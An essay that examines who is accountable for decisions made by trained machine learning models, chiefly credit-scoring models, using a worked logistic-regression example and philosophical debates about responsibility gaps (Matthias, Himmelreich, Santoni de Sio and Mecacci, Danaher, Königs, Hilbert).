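# Accountability for decisions made by machine learning systems whose parameters engineers do not set directly

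## How a model gets its parameters, and what accountability means

When a lender refuses a credit application because a machine learning model classed the applicant as a bad risk, someone should have to explain the refusal and face consequences if it was wrong, but it is not obvious who. The loan officer did not work out the score. The engineers who built the model never considered this applicant, and they did not directly set the numbers used to calculate the score. An optimisation procedure set those numbers, called the model's parameters, using the records of past borrowers. Much of the philosophical and legal argument about such decisions starts from this fact. How much it matters depends on what people still decide when a model is trained, and on what accountability means.

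### A written rule and a trained model

Suppose first that a programmer writes the lender's rule by hand: refuse anyone who is using more than 70 per cent of their credit limit and has held their job for less than a year. Someone chose both figures, so a customer or a court can ask why 70 and not 80, and the programmer, or the credit committee that ordered the rule, can give a reason, even if it is a poor one.

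To build a trained model, an engineer writes a formula and leaves blanks in it. Logistic regression is one of the simplest. Let x₁ be the share of the credit limit that a borrower is using, and x₂ the length of the borrower's employment on a scale from 0 to 1. The model computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and turns the result into a probability of default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the intercept, b. The engineer supplies records of past borrowers whose outcomes the lender knows (label y = 1 for a default, 0 for repayment) and an objective function, a quantity that people choose for training to maximize or minimize. The usual choice here is a loss to minimize. If p is the model's predicted probability of default, the loss is −ln p for a borrower who defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for one who repaid. It is near zero when the model gave a high probability to what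 happened, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Dan Jurafsky and James Martin's textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* (2025) gives the slope of this loss with respect to any weight as (p − y) times the input that the weight multiplies. Training multiplies that slope by a fraction, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight.

Before the first training step, both weights and the intercept are 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The first record describes a borrower with inputs (0.8, 0.2) who defaulted, so y = 1. With every parameter at 0, z is 0 and the prediction p is 0.5, so the error, p − y, is −0.5.

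| Parameter | Before | Slope of the loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ (credit limit in use) | 0 | −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4 | 0.2 |
| w₂ (length of employment) | 0 | −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1 | 0.05 |
| b (intercept) | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

With the new values, the model gives the same borrower a default probability of about 0.60, and the loss on that record falls from 0.69 to 0.51. Nobody chose 0.2, 0.05 or 0.25. The positive weight on employment makes no sense as credit policy, since it means that a longer time in a job raises the predicted risk of default. It is positive because the model had been trained on only one borrower, who defaulted.

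The second record is a borrower with inputs (0.3, 0.9) who repaid. The same arithmetic moves the weights to about 0.11 and −0.21 and the intercept to −0.04, so long employment now counts in an applicant's favour, though again nobody decided that it should. Real training runs through many thousands or millions of records, often several times, until the loss stops falling.

For logistic regression, the loss has a single lowest point, so an engineer can at least defend the final parameters as the ones that fit the data best by that measure. For neural networks, Jurafsky and Martin note that gradient descent, the training procedure, can settle in a low point that is not the lowest, and that engineers start the weights at small random values. Two training runs on the same borrowers' data can therefore produce different parameters, and an applicant near the borderline may pass with one set and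 fail with the other.

### Billions of parameters

Lenders already use networks far larger than the example. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a credit model at the digital bank Nubank, built around a transformer with 330 million parameters. Transformers are also the kind of network that underlies language models. The Nubank model is used in credit decisions for more than 100 million customers. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models at the financial company Revolut that have between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and handle credit scoring among other tasks. In payments, *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-month live trial of a risk model with about 7 billion parameters.

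Training a large network still means finding the slope of the loss for each parameter and taking a small step against it, though the slope for a parameter deep inside the network depends on every layer between it and the output. The larger difference is that most of the network's parameters multiply unnamed intermediate quantities produced by other parameters. In the toy model, w₂ multiplies employment, so anyone can tell from its sign whether employment raises or lowers the output.

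Nubank's earlier model used features that analysts had designed, such as average spending over some period, while its transformer works from the raw transactions. Braithwaite and colleagues found that they could drop 90 per cent of the hand-made transaction features that the transformer had made redundant, with no loss of performance. The transformer improved on the old model by 1.25 per cent in AUC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks defaulters as riskier than people who repay. The bank counts that as three times the gain from a typical successful upgrade. The bank benefits, but refused customers have a harder time challenging the decision, because a person can dispute a feature like "average spending over six months" but mostly can't dispute a learned one.

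### What people choose

Training fills in the parameters only after people have settled nearly everything around them. For a credit model they choose at least the following.

- The objective function. Revolut's engineers first trained their network to reconstruct hidden pieces of customers' banking histories, and then adapted it to separate goals. One was predicting default; another was predicting whether a customer would yield a gross profit. A lender that ranked applicants by the profit model would turn away different people.
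- The data and the labels. "Default" has no natural definition. Nubank's label marks a customer who is 65 days late on a payment six months after the scoring date, so one who is 60 days late does not count. Revolut's covers default within the first 12 months of use. Revolut's engineers also had to pick how much history to learn from, and took 25 months, weighing the risk that old events mislead against the risk that a short window leaves out unusual ones.
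- The architecture, meaning the formula with its blanks: which inputs it takes, how they combine, and how many parameters there are. Revolut built three sizes so that its teams could choose by budget.
- The training settings, such as the learning rate and the starting values. Engineers call these hyperparameters, because the designer sets them and the training data do not.
- The decision threshold. A model of this kind produces a probability, and a refusal needs a cut-off. At 0.60, the borrower in the worked example fails under a threshold of 0.5 and passes under one of 0.7.
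- The tests, including which measure counts and what result is good enough to launch. Nubank checked its model on a further six months of data from after the training period, since labels take six months to mature and the model can never learn from the latest transactions.
- Where the system is used, and who watches it. Nubank applied its model to every customer in one market and monitors the inputs for drift. Its checks on the data turned up a fault in which early repayments on buy-now-pay-later purchases changed the dates of old transactions, so that information from the future leaked into the records. No parameter was at fault there.

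An essay on AIhub concludes from lists like this one that when a system seems to "decide" something, it is applying objectives and constraints that people chose. That is right about the policy but less clearly right about a single refusal, because the same team could make all the same choices, start training from different random values, and end up with a system that refuses someone else.

### Not set by hand, hard to read, still learning

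People often say that "nobody controls" a learned model. This can refer to three facts: engineers do not set the parameters by hand, the parameters of a large model are hard to interpret, and some systems keep changing their parameters after release. Any of these can be true without the others.

The toy model above is learned and fully readable, so learned parameters do not by themselves make a model opaque. Opacity is the difficulty of finding out why a model gave an output, and size is only one source of it. Kun (2025) writes in *Can AI be Accountable?* that even professionals cannot understand the inner workings of much AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in heise online's summary, likewise describes the functioning of current general-purpose models as insufficiently researched. Secrecy is another source. Ostroukhov and colleagues publish only relative improvements for Revolut's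 models because the absolute figures are commercially sensitive, so an outsider cannot learn from their paper how often the credit model is wrong. A third source is the reader's lack of expertise, which can make even a logistic regression opaque to the person it turns down.

Machine learning systems learn in use less often than their name suggests. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers ordinarily train a language model once and then freeze it. A bank that waits six months for its labels cannot update its credit model after each customer. Whether a model learns in use matters to arguments about responsibility. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", a harm for which someone seemingly ought to answer although no one meets the conditions for responsibility. He had in mind machines that learn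 from their interactions, according to a text from the Dutch university federation 4TU. Whether a model learns in use also affects the evidence available in a dispute. A lender that has kept a frozen model can run a disputed application through it again a year later and get the score that led to the refusal. If the parameters have kept changing, the model that refused the applicant may no longer exist unless someone saved a copy.

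Engineers can still change a model's parameters directly, because each parameter is a number in a file that anyone with access can overwrite. But it is hard to know what the change will do. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for studying edits to language models, includes a test in which a single edit was meant to make a model place China in Antarctica. The edit severely damaged the whole model, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, fiftyfold. Two other edits made by the same method left perplexity almost unchanged. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical account that traces such side effects to directions in a model's internal representations that carry very weak signals, which even a small, local edit can overwhelm.

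Evidence of more deliberate editing has appeared since November 2026, and it somewhat weakens the claim that no one can set parameters on purpose. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, inspect and rewrite the parameters of smaller language models without any training. Three separate attempts to improve the same small model at mathematics raised its accuracy on unseen problems by 29, 5 and 27 percentage points. The best of these edits changed 1,023 parameters and the worst changed more than a million. In six of the 16 searches, the agent kept the original parameters in the end. One discarded edit to a larger model had raised its score on practice problems by almost 30 points but slightly lowered its score on new ones. Fan and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter model edit itself, and one session raised its accuracy on new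 problems by 6.6 points. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family, given the same task and tools, reduced its own accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

In both studies the editor made changes, measured the results and kept what worked, whereas the programmer who replaces 70 with 80 knows which customers the change will affect. The studies used language models doing mathematics, and no one has shown the same for a credit model. For now, though, a lender that wants to correct a bad pattern of refusals will do better to change the data, the threshold or the objective and train again than to look for the parameter responsible.

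### Accountability as a relation

In everyday speech, "accountable" can mean open, fair, responsive or simply decent. The political scientist Mark Bovens wanted a definition that an observer could check for, and writing on algorithms now commonly starts from the narrow one in his *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). It treats accountability as a relation between two parties. One, called the actor, must explain what it did and give good reasons for it. The other, called the forum, can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may then face consequences.

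Each part matters in the case of the refused loan. The actor is the lender, since an actor can be an organisation as well as a person. The forum need not have given the lender its task, so it might be a court, a banking supervisor or an ombudsman. The lender must have a formal or informal obligation to come forward, so publishing a web page about responsible AI and taking no questions is not enough. The forum must be able to question whether the lender's explanation is adequate, and then judge the lender's conduct.

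Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since reporting and debate might be enough. Bovens includes them, arguing that without the possibility of a sanction, giving an account is only a non-committal supply of information. But Bovens uses the broader word "consequences" to leave room for ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still often obtain redress. Kun is stricter, holding that there is no accountability without sanctions, and adds that the purpose of accountability is to get the system changed for the people it will deal with next. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, lists the standards of judgement as a separate element. This addition is useful for credit decisions, where a lender may meet a standard of accuracy but fail one of fairness.

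Treating the model itself as the actor does not work, because a model cannot be under an obligation or have anything to lose, and retraining it is a repair that its owner carries out. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" for this reason. They recall the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's comparison of blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which played a causal part but intended nothing. Kun sometimes describes an AI as the agent that a forum questions and sanctions, but in Kun's own account of how this would work, the forum questions "a responsible party".

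On Bovens's definition, the actor has to justify its conduct. No one at the bank can justify a weight of 0.05 on employment, because no one adopted it for a reason. But the bank chose to count 65 days late as default, to refuse applicants above a certain score, and to put the model into service after certain tests. A forum can ask about those choices without reading any parameters, though the answers might not satisfy the person who was refused.

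### Cause, blame, liability and openness

Accountability in this sense is easy to confuse with several related concepts, and many arguments about AI go wrong because they switch from one concept to another.

The score caused the refusal, and a missed payment or a mistake in a credit bureau's file may also have contributed. Tracing these causes does not by itself assign blame. *FunnelAudit* (2026), a method for tracing results in recommender systems back to the component that produced them, distinguishes causal responsibility from moral and legal blame. Sometimes the parties can't even agree on the causes. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool used by the American health insurer UnitedHealth. The suit alleges that the tool denied care that physicians had approved, and that the company knew of a 90 per cent error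 rate and counted on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The court can demand an account from the insurer whichever version is true. The allegation about appeals raises a separate problem, because a forum can judge few decisions if hardly anyone brings a case to it.

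Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise. In the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis, which Cooper and colleagues take from Nissenbaum, a person is to blame for a harm when they caused it and were at fault in doing so. A data scientist who knew that the payment records were corrupt and trained a model on them anyway meets both conditions. Suppose instead that a lender's staff worked carefully, but its model still turned down someone who would have repaid. Any model that predicts default will make some errors of this kind. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the lender still owes the supervisor an explanation of how often this happens and why it accepts that rate. Someone can also be to blame without being held accountable, as when the data scientist has left the company and no forum ever asks for an explanation.

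Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and only some rules require fault. A lender could owe the applicant money under a rule that ignores how careful it was. It could also meet its liability by paying a settlement, without giving any account of its actions. An ombudsman's inquiry, by contrast, can lead to a full explanation and a public rebuke but no compensation.

Transparency is different from accountability, though it is the concept people most often mistake for it. If Nubank published all 330 million parameters, a refused customer would learn nothing useful, and nobody at the bank would have to answer questions. Bovens counts openness as a very important prerequisite for accountability, since a forum needs information, but openness does not amount to accountability unless a particular forum scrutinises that information. A supervisor can also hold a lender to account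 for a model that the public never sees, if it has the power to inspect the lender's labels, thresholds and test results in confidence and to order changes.

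## The argument that no one has enough control to be responsible

A supervisor can demand an account from a lender even if nobody there deserves blame. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), went further and argued that some machines cause harm for which it would be unjust to blame anyone or make anyone pay. Much of what philosophers have since written about responsibility for AI either builds on that paper or tries to refute it. Its argument, slightly rearranged, goes as follows.

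1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. Control requires knowing the particular facts and being able to choose freely among alternative actions.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operating manual specifies how the machine will behave, and this passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.
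3. When a machine changes its own rules of behaviour by learning, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. So nobody can justly hold either of them responsible for that behaviour.
5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. Society therefore faces a growing number of harms for which no one is responsible, and the traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot close this gap.

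Matthias illustrates the second premise with a candle, whose "manual" is what everybody knows about candles. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode.

Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault even without learning machines. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm with a 20-minute radio delay and the vehicle falls into a hole, society blames no one and bears the loss. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

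### The elevator and the biopsy

The elevators in Matthias's best-known case learn by trial and error how people move around an office tower. They need to keep learning because traffic changes, for example when one floor hosts a week-long conference. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting and loses a lot of money as a result. The manufacturer can reply that the system has changed its own parameters since installation. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but it could not have foreseen or prevented this particular wait. In Matthias's view, a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors of this kind, so they are not defects.

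The second case is a real program that uses neural networks to find lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. Matthias describes it as meant for places with no experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer. A healthy patient who gets a positive result may suffer badly, emotionally and financially. But Matthias argues that the programmer did the best anyone could, and that requiring an expert to confirm each result would defeat the purpose of the machine.

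These cases have less in common than Matthias suggests. The elevator is unpredictable because it keeps learning after installation, but his account of the cancer program doesn't depend on such learning. Someone decided that the program should raise false alarms in order to avoid missing tumours, and a patient can ask that person why. The answer may well be a good one, but then the programmer has justified a risk rather than lost control. There are also other options besides an expert for every patient and no expert at all. If the program hardly ever misses a cancer, only its positive results need a second opinion.

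Both cases rest on a history of programming in which the programmer gradually loses control. At first, a programmer writes every statement and can find and fix every error. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from a stock of written rules, the programmer may not know in what order the computer will apply the rules but can still read and correct them. A neural network has no written rules, so its makers have to test it to infer what it has learned. If it also learns in use, the test results go out of date. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program. Finally, autonomous agents may act where their makers cannot see them. Matthias says that by this stage the programmer has changed from a coder into a "creator of software organisms".

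This history concerns control over the mechanism. People can lose that control and still decide what the mechanism is for and whether anyone uses it. Matthias himself notes that the designer of a neural network still chooses its architecture and decides what its inputs and outputs mean. The next section considers whether such choices, above all the choice of objective function, make people responsible for the results.

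### Control of an outcome and control of a risk

The first premise is plausible, but it leaves open what exactly a person has to control. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, discusses a commander who orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone bombs soldiers who were trying to surrender. Himmelreich grants that responsibility requires control, and defines control quite demandingly. A person controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order they can give such that

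- in all relevantly similar situations where they give it, the outcome occurs, and
- in all relevantly similar situations where they don't, it does not occur.

By this test, the commander does not control the bombing of these particular soldiers, because in many similar situations the drone would have picked other targets, or none. But the commander does control whether there is a drone in the air that might bomb someone. Himmelreich calls this a "probabilistic outcome" and argues that controlling it is enough to meet the control requirement.

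Two further cases support this. In one, a killer starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which one dies, but no one would accept that as an excuse. In the other, a mountain rescue commander orders a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The decision may have been right, so perhaps the commander deserves no blame, but the commander still has to answer for taking the risk. Similarly, a lender that puts a credit model into service may not know which good borrowers the model will turn away, but the lender decides whether borrowers face that risk.

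Many people will feel that this is too lenient, since the commander seems responsible for the deaths themselves and not just for the risk of them. Himmelreich identifies three claims that cannot all be true: the commander did not control this bombing, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for this bombing. Himmelreich rejects the third. Other philosophers use a weaker notion of control and reject the first. Others reject the second. Some of them hold, for instance, that people can be responsible for something they did not control if it can be traced to something they did control. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but could have decided not to drink. Any of these responses would block Matthias's conclusion.

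I think the weak point in Himmelreich's reply is that he deliberately separates control from knowledge, while Matthias's first premise includes both. The probabilistic outcome is that some target is bombed or none is, so a commander who sends out a well-tested drone controls the same outcome as one who sends out an untested drone. The two commanders differ in the size of the risk and in what they knew about it. A defender of Matthias can therefore still appeal to lack of knowledge, because someone who releases a learning machine may have no idea of the odds, whereas the killer knows that they are one in two.

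Not knowing how a machine will behave excuses someone only if they also had no good reason to suspect that they didn't know. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a manager who allows a car onto public roads while knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. The manager can't foresee the particular crash, but can foresee that the car may crash in ways nobody can predict, and could keep it off the road.

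The premise is weaker still for liability. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and liability together, and Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, object that this applies the control requirement too broadly. The law already makes parents, pet owners and factory owners pay for some damage they did not control. On this view, any gap is only in moral responsibility.

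### Models that stop learning before release

The third premise concerns machines that change their own rules while in operation. A typical credit model does not do this, because its parameters are fixed before release.

This makes the model's output easy to predict, because the lender can simply run it. The lender has the score before it sends the applicant a refusal, so it can have someone look at the case first. A bank with 100 million customers will not do this for most of them. Matthias counts such cases as impossible to supervise, since he includes those where supervision is impossible "for economic reasons". But a lender that finds review too expensive has not lost control of its decisions, because it chose how much to spend on reviewing them.

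The lender can't know whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A loan officer working with pencil and paper would not have known either, so machine learning does not cause this ignorance.

Two difficulties remain for frozen models. They are opaque, so a refusal that rests on an accident of the training data can look just like a sound one. Tests may also mislead. Marino and Tamburrini point out that good test results show that a model will do well on new cases only if the test cases are representative, and that this assumption is about as hard to justify as any other inference from past to future. A model can also fit its training and test data well and still do badly elsewhere.

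A lender, for example, has repayment records only for people to whom it gave loans, so it does not know whether the people it refused would have repaid. The tests are therefore least informative about wrongful refusals, the mistakes that matter most to this argument.

Even so, both difficulties are easier to deal with when a model is frozen. The lender can keep testing the same model for as long as it uses it, and can withdraw the model if it finds a fault. Lenders that retrain their models every few months need to test each new version, and the elevator in Matthias's example might need new tests every day.

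### Two footnotes

In a footnote to the elevator case, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators if its manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

The concession is larger than he acknowledges. It means that the manufacturer can be responsible for the sale, which it controlled, even though it did not control the half-hour wait. It also restores much of the second premise. The manufacturer cannot list everything a learning machine will do in its manual, but it can state how often the machine errs and in what conditions nobody has tested it. A buyer who reads this and installs the machine anyway has accepted a known risk, much as the buyer of a candle does. But the executive on the 34th floor never saw the manual, and people applying for loans don't see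 one either. A warning can therefore move responsibility from the developer to the deployer, but not to the person harmed.

In the other footnote, Matthias admits that people may be able to predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically. They may know, for example, that 97 per cent of elevators operate within 1 per cent of their best performance. He dismisses such predictions as useless for questions of responsibility because they are "not a guarantee against errors of the machine".

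No such figure guarantees anything about a particular wait, but the same is true of medicines. A drug company may know that one patient in ten thousand will react badly to a drug without knowing which one, and people still expect it to answer for selling the drug. If responsibility required a guarantee, there would be responsibility gaps throughout modern technology, and learning would have little to do with them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) makes a related argument that the programmer of a weapon decides when and how it learns, can predict its "non-local" behaviour, and so can be responsible for what it does.

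The error rates of a frozen model can be estimated quite precisely. Suppose a lender tests its model on 10,000 past borrowers who repaid, and finds that the model would have refused 800 of them. If those borrowers were a random sample, the refusal rate among similar people is very probably between 7.5 and 8.5 per cent. Even without knowing in advance who will be refused, a supervisor can ask why the lender accepts that rate, whether a different model would have a lower one, and whether the 800 come disproportionately from one part of the population.

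Matthias's footnote contains a better argument, which Marino and Tamburrini help to clarify. They discuss "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a mathematical theory in which a successful learner, given enough random examples, will with probability at least 1 − δ find a rule that is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases. If ε is 0.03, the guarantee allows about 3,000 errors in 100,000 decisions. It limits the number of errors but not their severity. In an elevator system, the errors might make 3 per cent of rides a little slow, or one error might trap someone who is having a heart attack. The guarantee also rests on assumptions that often fail in practice, such as every training example being labelled correctly.

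A manufacturer might know its machine's error rate and still be unable to foresee a rare, terrible error. This is a serious concern for a robot that moves around people's homes. It matters less for a credit model, which can only produce a score and whose worst errors the lender can mostly list in advance.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the dispute has suffered because participants treat "responsibility" as one thing. They distinguish four kinds and argue that AI can create a gap in each.

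| Kind of responsibility | What it consists of | How AI can open a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Blameworthiness for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control | No individual could have predicted or prevented a crash involving an automated car |
| Moral accountability | A person's duty, in some circumstances, to explain their reasons and actions to others | A doctor can't explain to a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
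| Public accountability | The duty of public agents to explain their actions to a public forum | A government relies on a private contractor's system, which outsiders can't easily scrutinise |
| Active responsibility | The duty to promote shared goals and values, including preventing harm | Engineers or managers look only at a system's technical benefits |

Matthias's argument is about the first kind of gap. Even if it succeeded, a lender could still have a duty to explain a refusal, and its engineers could still have a duty to look for faults before release. The other gaps could also remain if the argument failed. A loan officer who can't tell a customer why the loan was refused is in the same position as the doctor, whether or not anyone is to blame for the refusal.

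The causes differ too. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace the gap in public accountability partly to where decisions are made. Officials who dealt with citizens face to face had some discretion. When an agency automates its decisions, much of that discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. They cite Virginia Eubanks's account of welfare systems in some American states, where private contractors could not or would not disclose why their systems had made mistakes. This can happen even with systems that do not use machine learning. Their category of public accountability covers only public bodies, but under the broader definition in the previous section, a private bank can also owe an account to a supervisor.

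The gap in active responsibility is the least familiar. It arises before any harm has occurred, when someone doesn't recognise a duty or isn't able to fulfil it. For example, a technology manager may sincerely believe that a new product benefits the public and that its effects on people's privacy or well-being are somebody else's concern. A soldier may know that an AI weapon must be used lawfully but have had too little training to resist pressure from superiors.

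They propose designing the organisation together with the machine. One requirement is that for each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in its design or use should understand what the system can and can't do, and know that others may justly hold them to account for what it does. Matthias treats the lack of such a person as a consequence of the technology, but for a credit model it looks more like the lender's failure to appoint one.

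### The wish to punish

A different gap would remain even if every victim received compensation. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher starts from the claim that people who suffer harm look for someone who deserves to be punished. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will want to punish the robots or the companies behind them. But robots lack the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment. Their makers will often not deserve it either, because they neither intended the harm nor were reckless or grossly negligent. People will then want to punish someone when no one deserves it, which Danaher calls the retribution gap.

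The first step rests on psychological evidence. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. Danaher also cites work by Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people, including those who say they favour deterrence, tend to choose punishments according to what the wrongdoer deserves. Danaher thinks the resulting gap is harder to close than a gap in compensation. An insurance fund can pay a victim when nobody was at fault, but it can't provide anyone who deserves punishment.

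If nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping punishment they deserve. Danaher accepts that a believer in retribution should therefore see no moral problem, but he thinks people's unmet wish to punish is still dangerous, because they may satisfy it by punishing a scapegoat.

Danaher's argument may not matter much for credit. A refused loan can do a lot of damage, but people refused one mostly want the loan or an explanation, and few want anyone to go to prison. The argument fits a death caused by a self-driving car much better. The risk of scapegoating also applies to credit, since an angry customer is likely to meet an employee who had no part in choosing the model.

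Danaher has since become more positive about some gaps, arguing in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that they are welcome when every option does some wrong. That might apply to a hospital with too few beds, but it's hard to see why it would apply to a lender, which can usually avoid doing wrong by making a better decision.

### Denying the gap, or accepting it calmly

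Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard treats responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new cases. They can hold an AI system itself to account by imposing sanctions on it, correcting its behaviour and checking that it improves, much as they do with one another.

Holding the model itself accountable faces the objection that a model has nothing to lose. Danaher worries that blaming robots would only trick people into believing they had found a proper target, while a company that deserved blame might escape. In one study, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing, so a company that wanted to avoid blame could design robots to attract it. *Responsibility gaps and technology* connects disagreements of this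 kind with an older philosophical dispute over how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment and gratitude.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, grants that responsibility gaps may exist but asks when they arise. If an engineer builds a highly autonomous vehicle and releases it without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders, the engineer is clearly to blame despite being unable to predict or control what the vehicle did. Unpredictability therefore does not excuse carelessness, let alone malice. If the allegation against UnitedHealth is true, it is a case of this sort, and there is no gap. Gaps could arise only where everyone took due care, and Königs complains that nobody has specified those situations.

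Königs also argues that such gaps would do little harm. People would still have a reason to be careful, contrary to the usual fear, because they can be blamed for carelessness. And it may be fair to make someone pay for damage even when they are not to blame for it.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), replies that a gap in responsibility is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is bad by definition. This is mostly a dispute about words, and Königs had anticipated it in a footnote, which says that if "gap" means a problematic absence of responsibility, the claim becomes that there are no gaps. Champagne's more substantial reply is that no one can foresee and limit the harm done by a truly autonomous machine, as Königs wants engineers to do. Nor can anyone infer from the harm that the maker was careless, because the two may be unconnected.

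That reply depends on a very strong notion of autonomy, resembling free will, which Champagne says no robot yet has. Champagne also relies on Matthias's elevator, which lacks that autonomy. The elevator adjusts its parameters to reduce waiting times, a goal its makers gave it. A credit model with frozen parameters is even further from free will. Champagne's reply therefore doesn't defeat Königs's argument as applied to the systems that lenders use now.

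Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a better counter-argument, though against an earlier paper by Simpson and Müller that compared AI to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though the builders took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some such gaps in responsibility are acceptable, but they argue that the standards for reasonable precaution are settled for bridges and still disputed for AI. They also warn against letting engineers alone set those standards, noting that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on what the profession considers acceptable. The same argument applies to Königs, since "due care" is undefined until someone decides how much care is due.

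It also suggests an answer to Königs's question about when gaps arise. Imagine a lender that tests its model for discrimination by sex, age and ethnicity and finds none. A year later it discovers that the model has been refusing people who moved house after a flood, because frequent moves correlated with default in the training data. If no careful lender would have thought to test for this, perhaps nobody is to blame for those refusals, and there is a small gap of the kind Matthias described. The lender would still have to correct the model and explain what went wrong. Once the case is known, other lenders can test for the same fault, and one that doesn't will not have the same excuse.

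## The argument that responsibility follows design choices

The lender in the flood example did not foresee whom its model would refuse, but its staff had chosen what the model should predict and which records it should learn from. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, bases a general theory of responsibility on choices of this kind. Martin Hilbert is a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, and the article appeared in the journal PNAS in October 2026. He mainly has in mind American lawsuits over chatbots and social media, and he discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation of that sort. His argument has roughly these steps:

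1. Nobody can train a machine learning model without an objective function, and a person always chooses it.
2. People also choose the training data, where and for whom the model runs, what to ask it, and how closely to watch it afterwards.
3. Every output therefore comes from an unbroken chain of human choices.
4. How responsible each person in the chain is depends on how specifically they intended the output, and on what they knew or should have known about the harm.
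5. Nobody needs to have foreseen the particular output. It is enough that their choices made harm of that category a foreseeable risk.
6. So people are always responsible for what an AI system does, and a court can work out which people.

Like Matthias, Hilbert accepts that engineers cannot predict a learned model's particular outputs. He thinks this is the whole point of machine learning, since a lookup table would do if they could. But he denies that engineers must be able to predict an output to be responsible for it.

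Hilbert supports the first step by going through the main kinds of machine learning. Even in "unsupervised" learning, where nobody labels the data, a researcher has to set a goal, such as compressing the data so that the network can reconstruct it. Developers of language models choose the goal of predicting the next piece of text.

This is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. The loss in the worked credit example, −ln p, would work just as well for a spam filter, so a refused applicant learns almost nothing from the choice of that formula. The important decision is usually what the model should predict.

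### Five layers and a die

Hilbert sorts the choices into five layers. The last column below applies them to lending.

| Layer | Who acts | What they choose | In a credit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | Investors, developer | What training rewards or penalises | Whether to predict default or profit |
| 1. Training and alignment | Developer | Data, architecture, later corrections to behaviour | Which past borrowers to learn from |
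| 2. Deployment | Deployer | Purpose, audience, safeguards, warnings | The cut-off for refusal, and which cases a person reviews |
| 3. Use | User | Prompts, instructions, misuse | What a loan officer enters |
| 4. Duty of care | Users, operators | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Whether to check refusals and withdraw a faulty model |

The scheme fits chatbots best, because the person harmed is often the user, whose instructions may have contributed to the harm. A loan applicant gives the model no instructions, so a lender cannot use layer 3 to pass responsibility to the applicant unless they lied on the form.

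Hilbert compares a model to a die to explain how responsibility can come in degrees. A manufacturer who makes a die with only one possible result knows what will come up, while one who makes a fair six-sided die chooses only the odds. If rolling the same number five times in a row did some damage, the fair die's manufacturer would not have intended the streak but could have worked out how often one would happen. Hilbert thinks a clear warning might then be enough to shift responsibility to whoever rolls the die.

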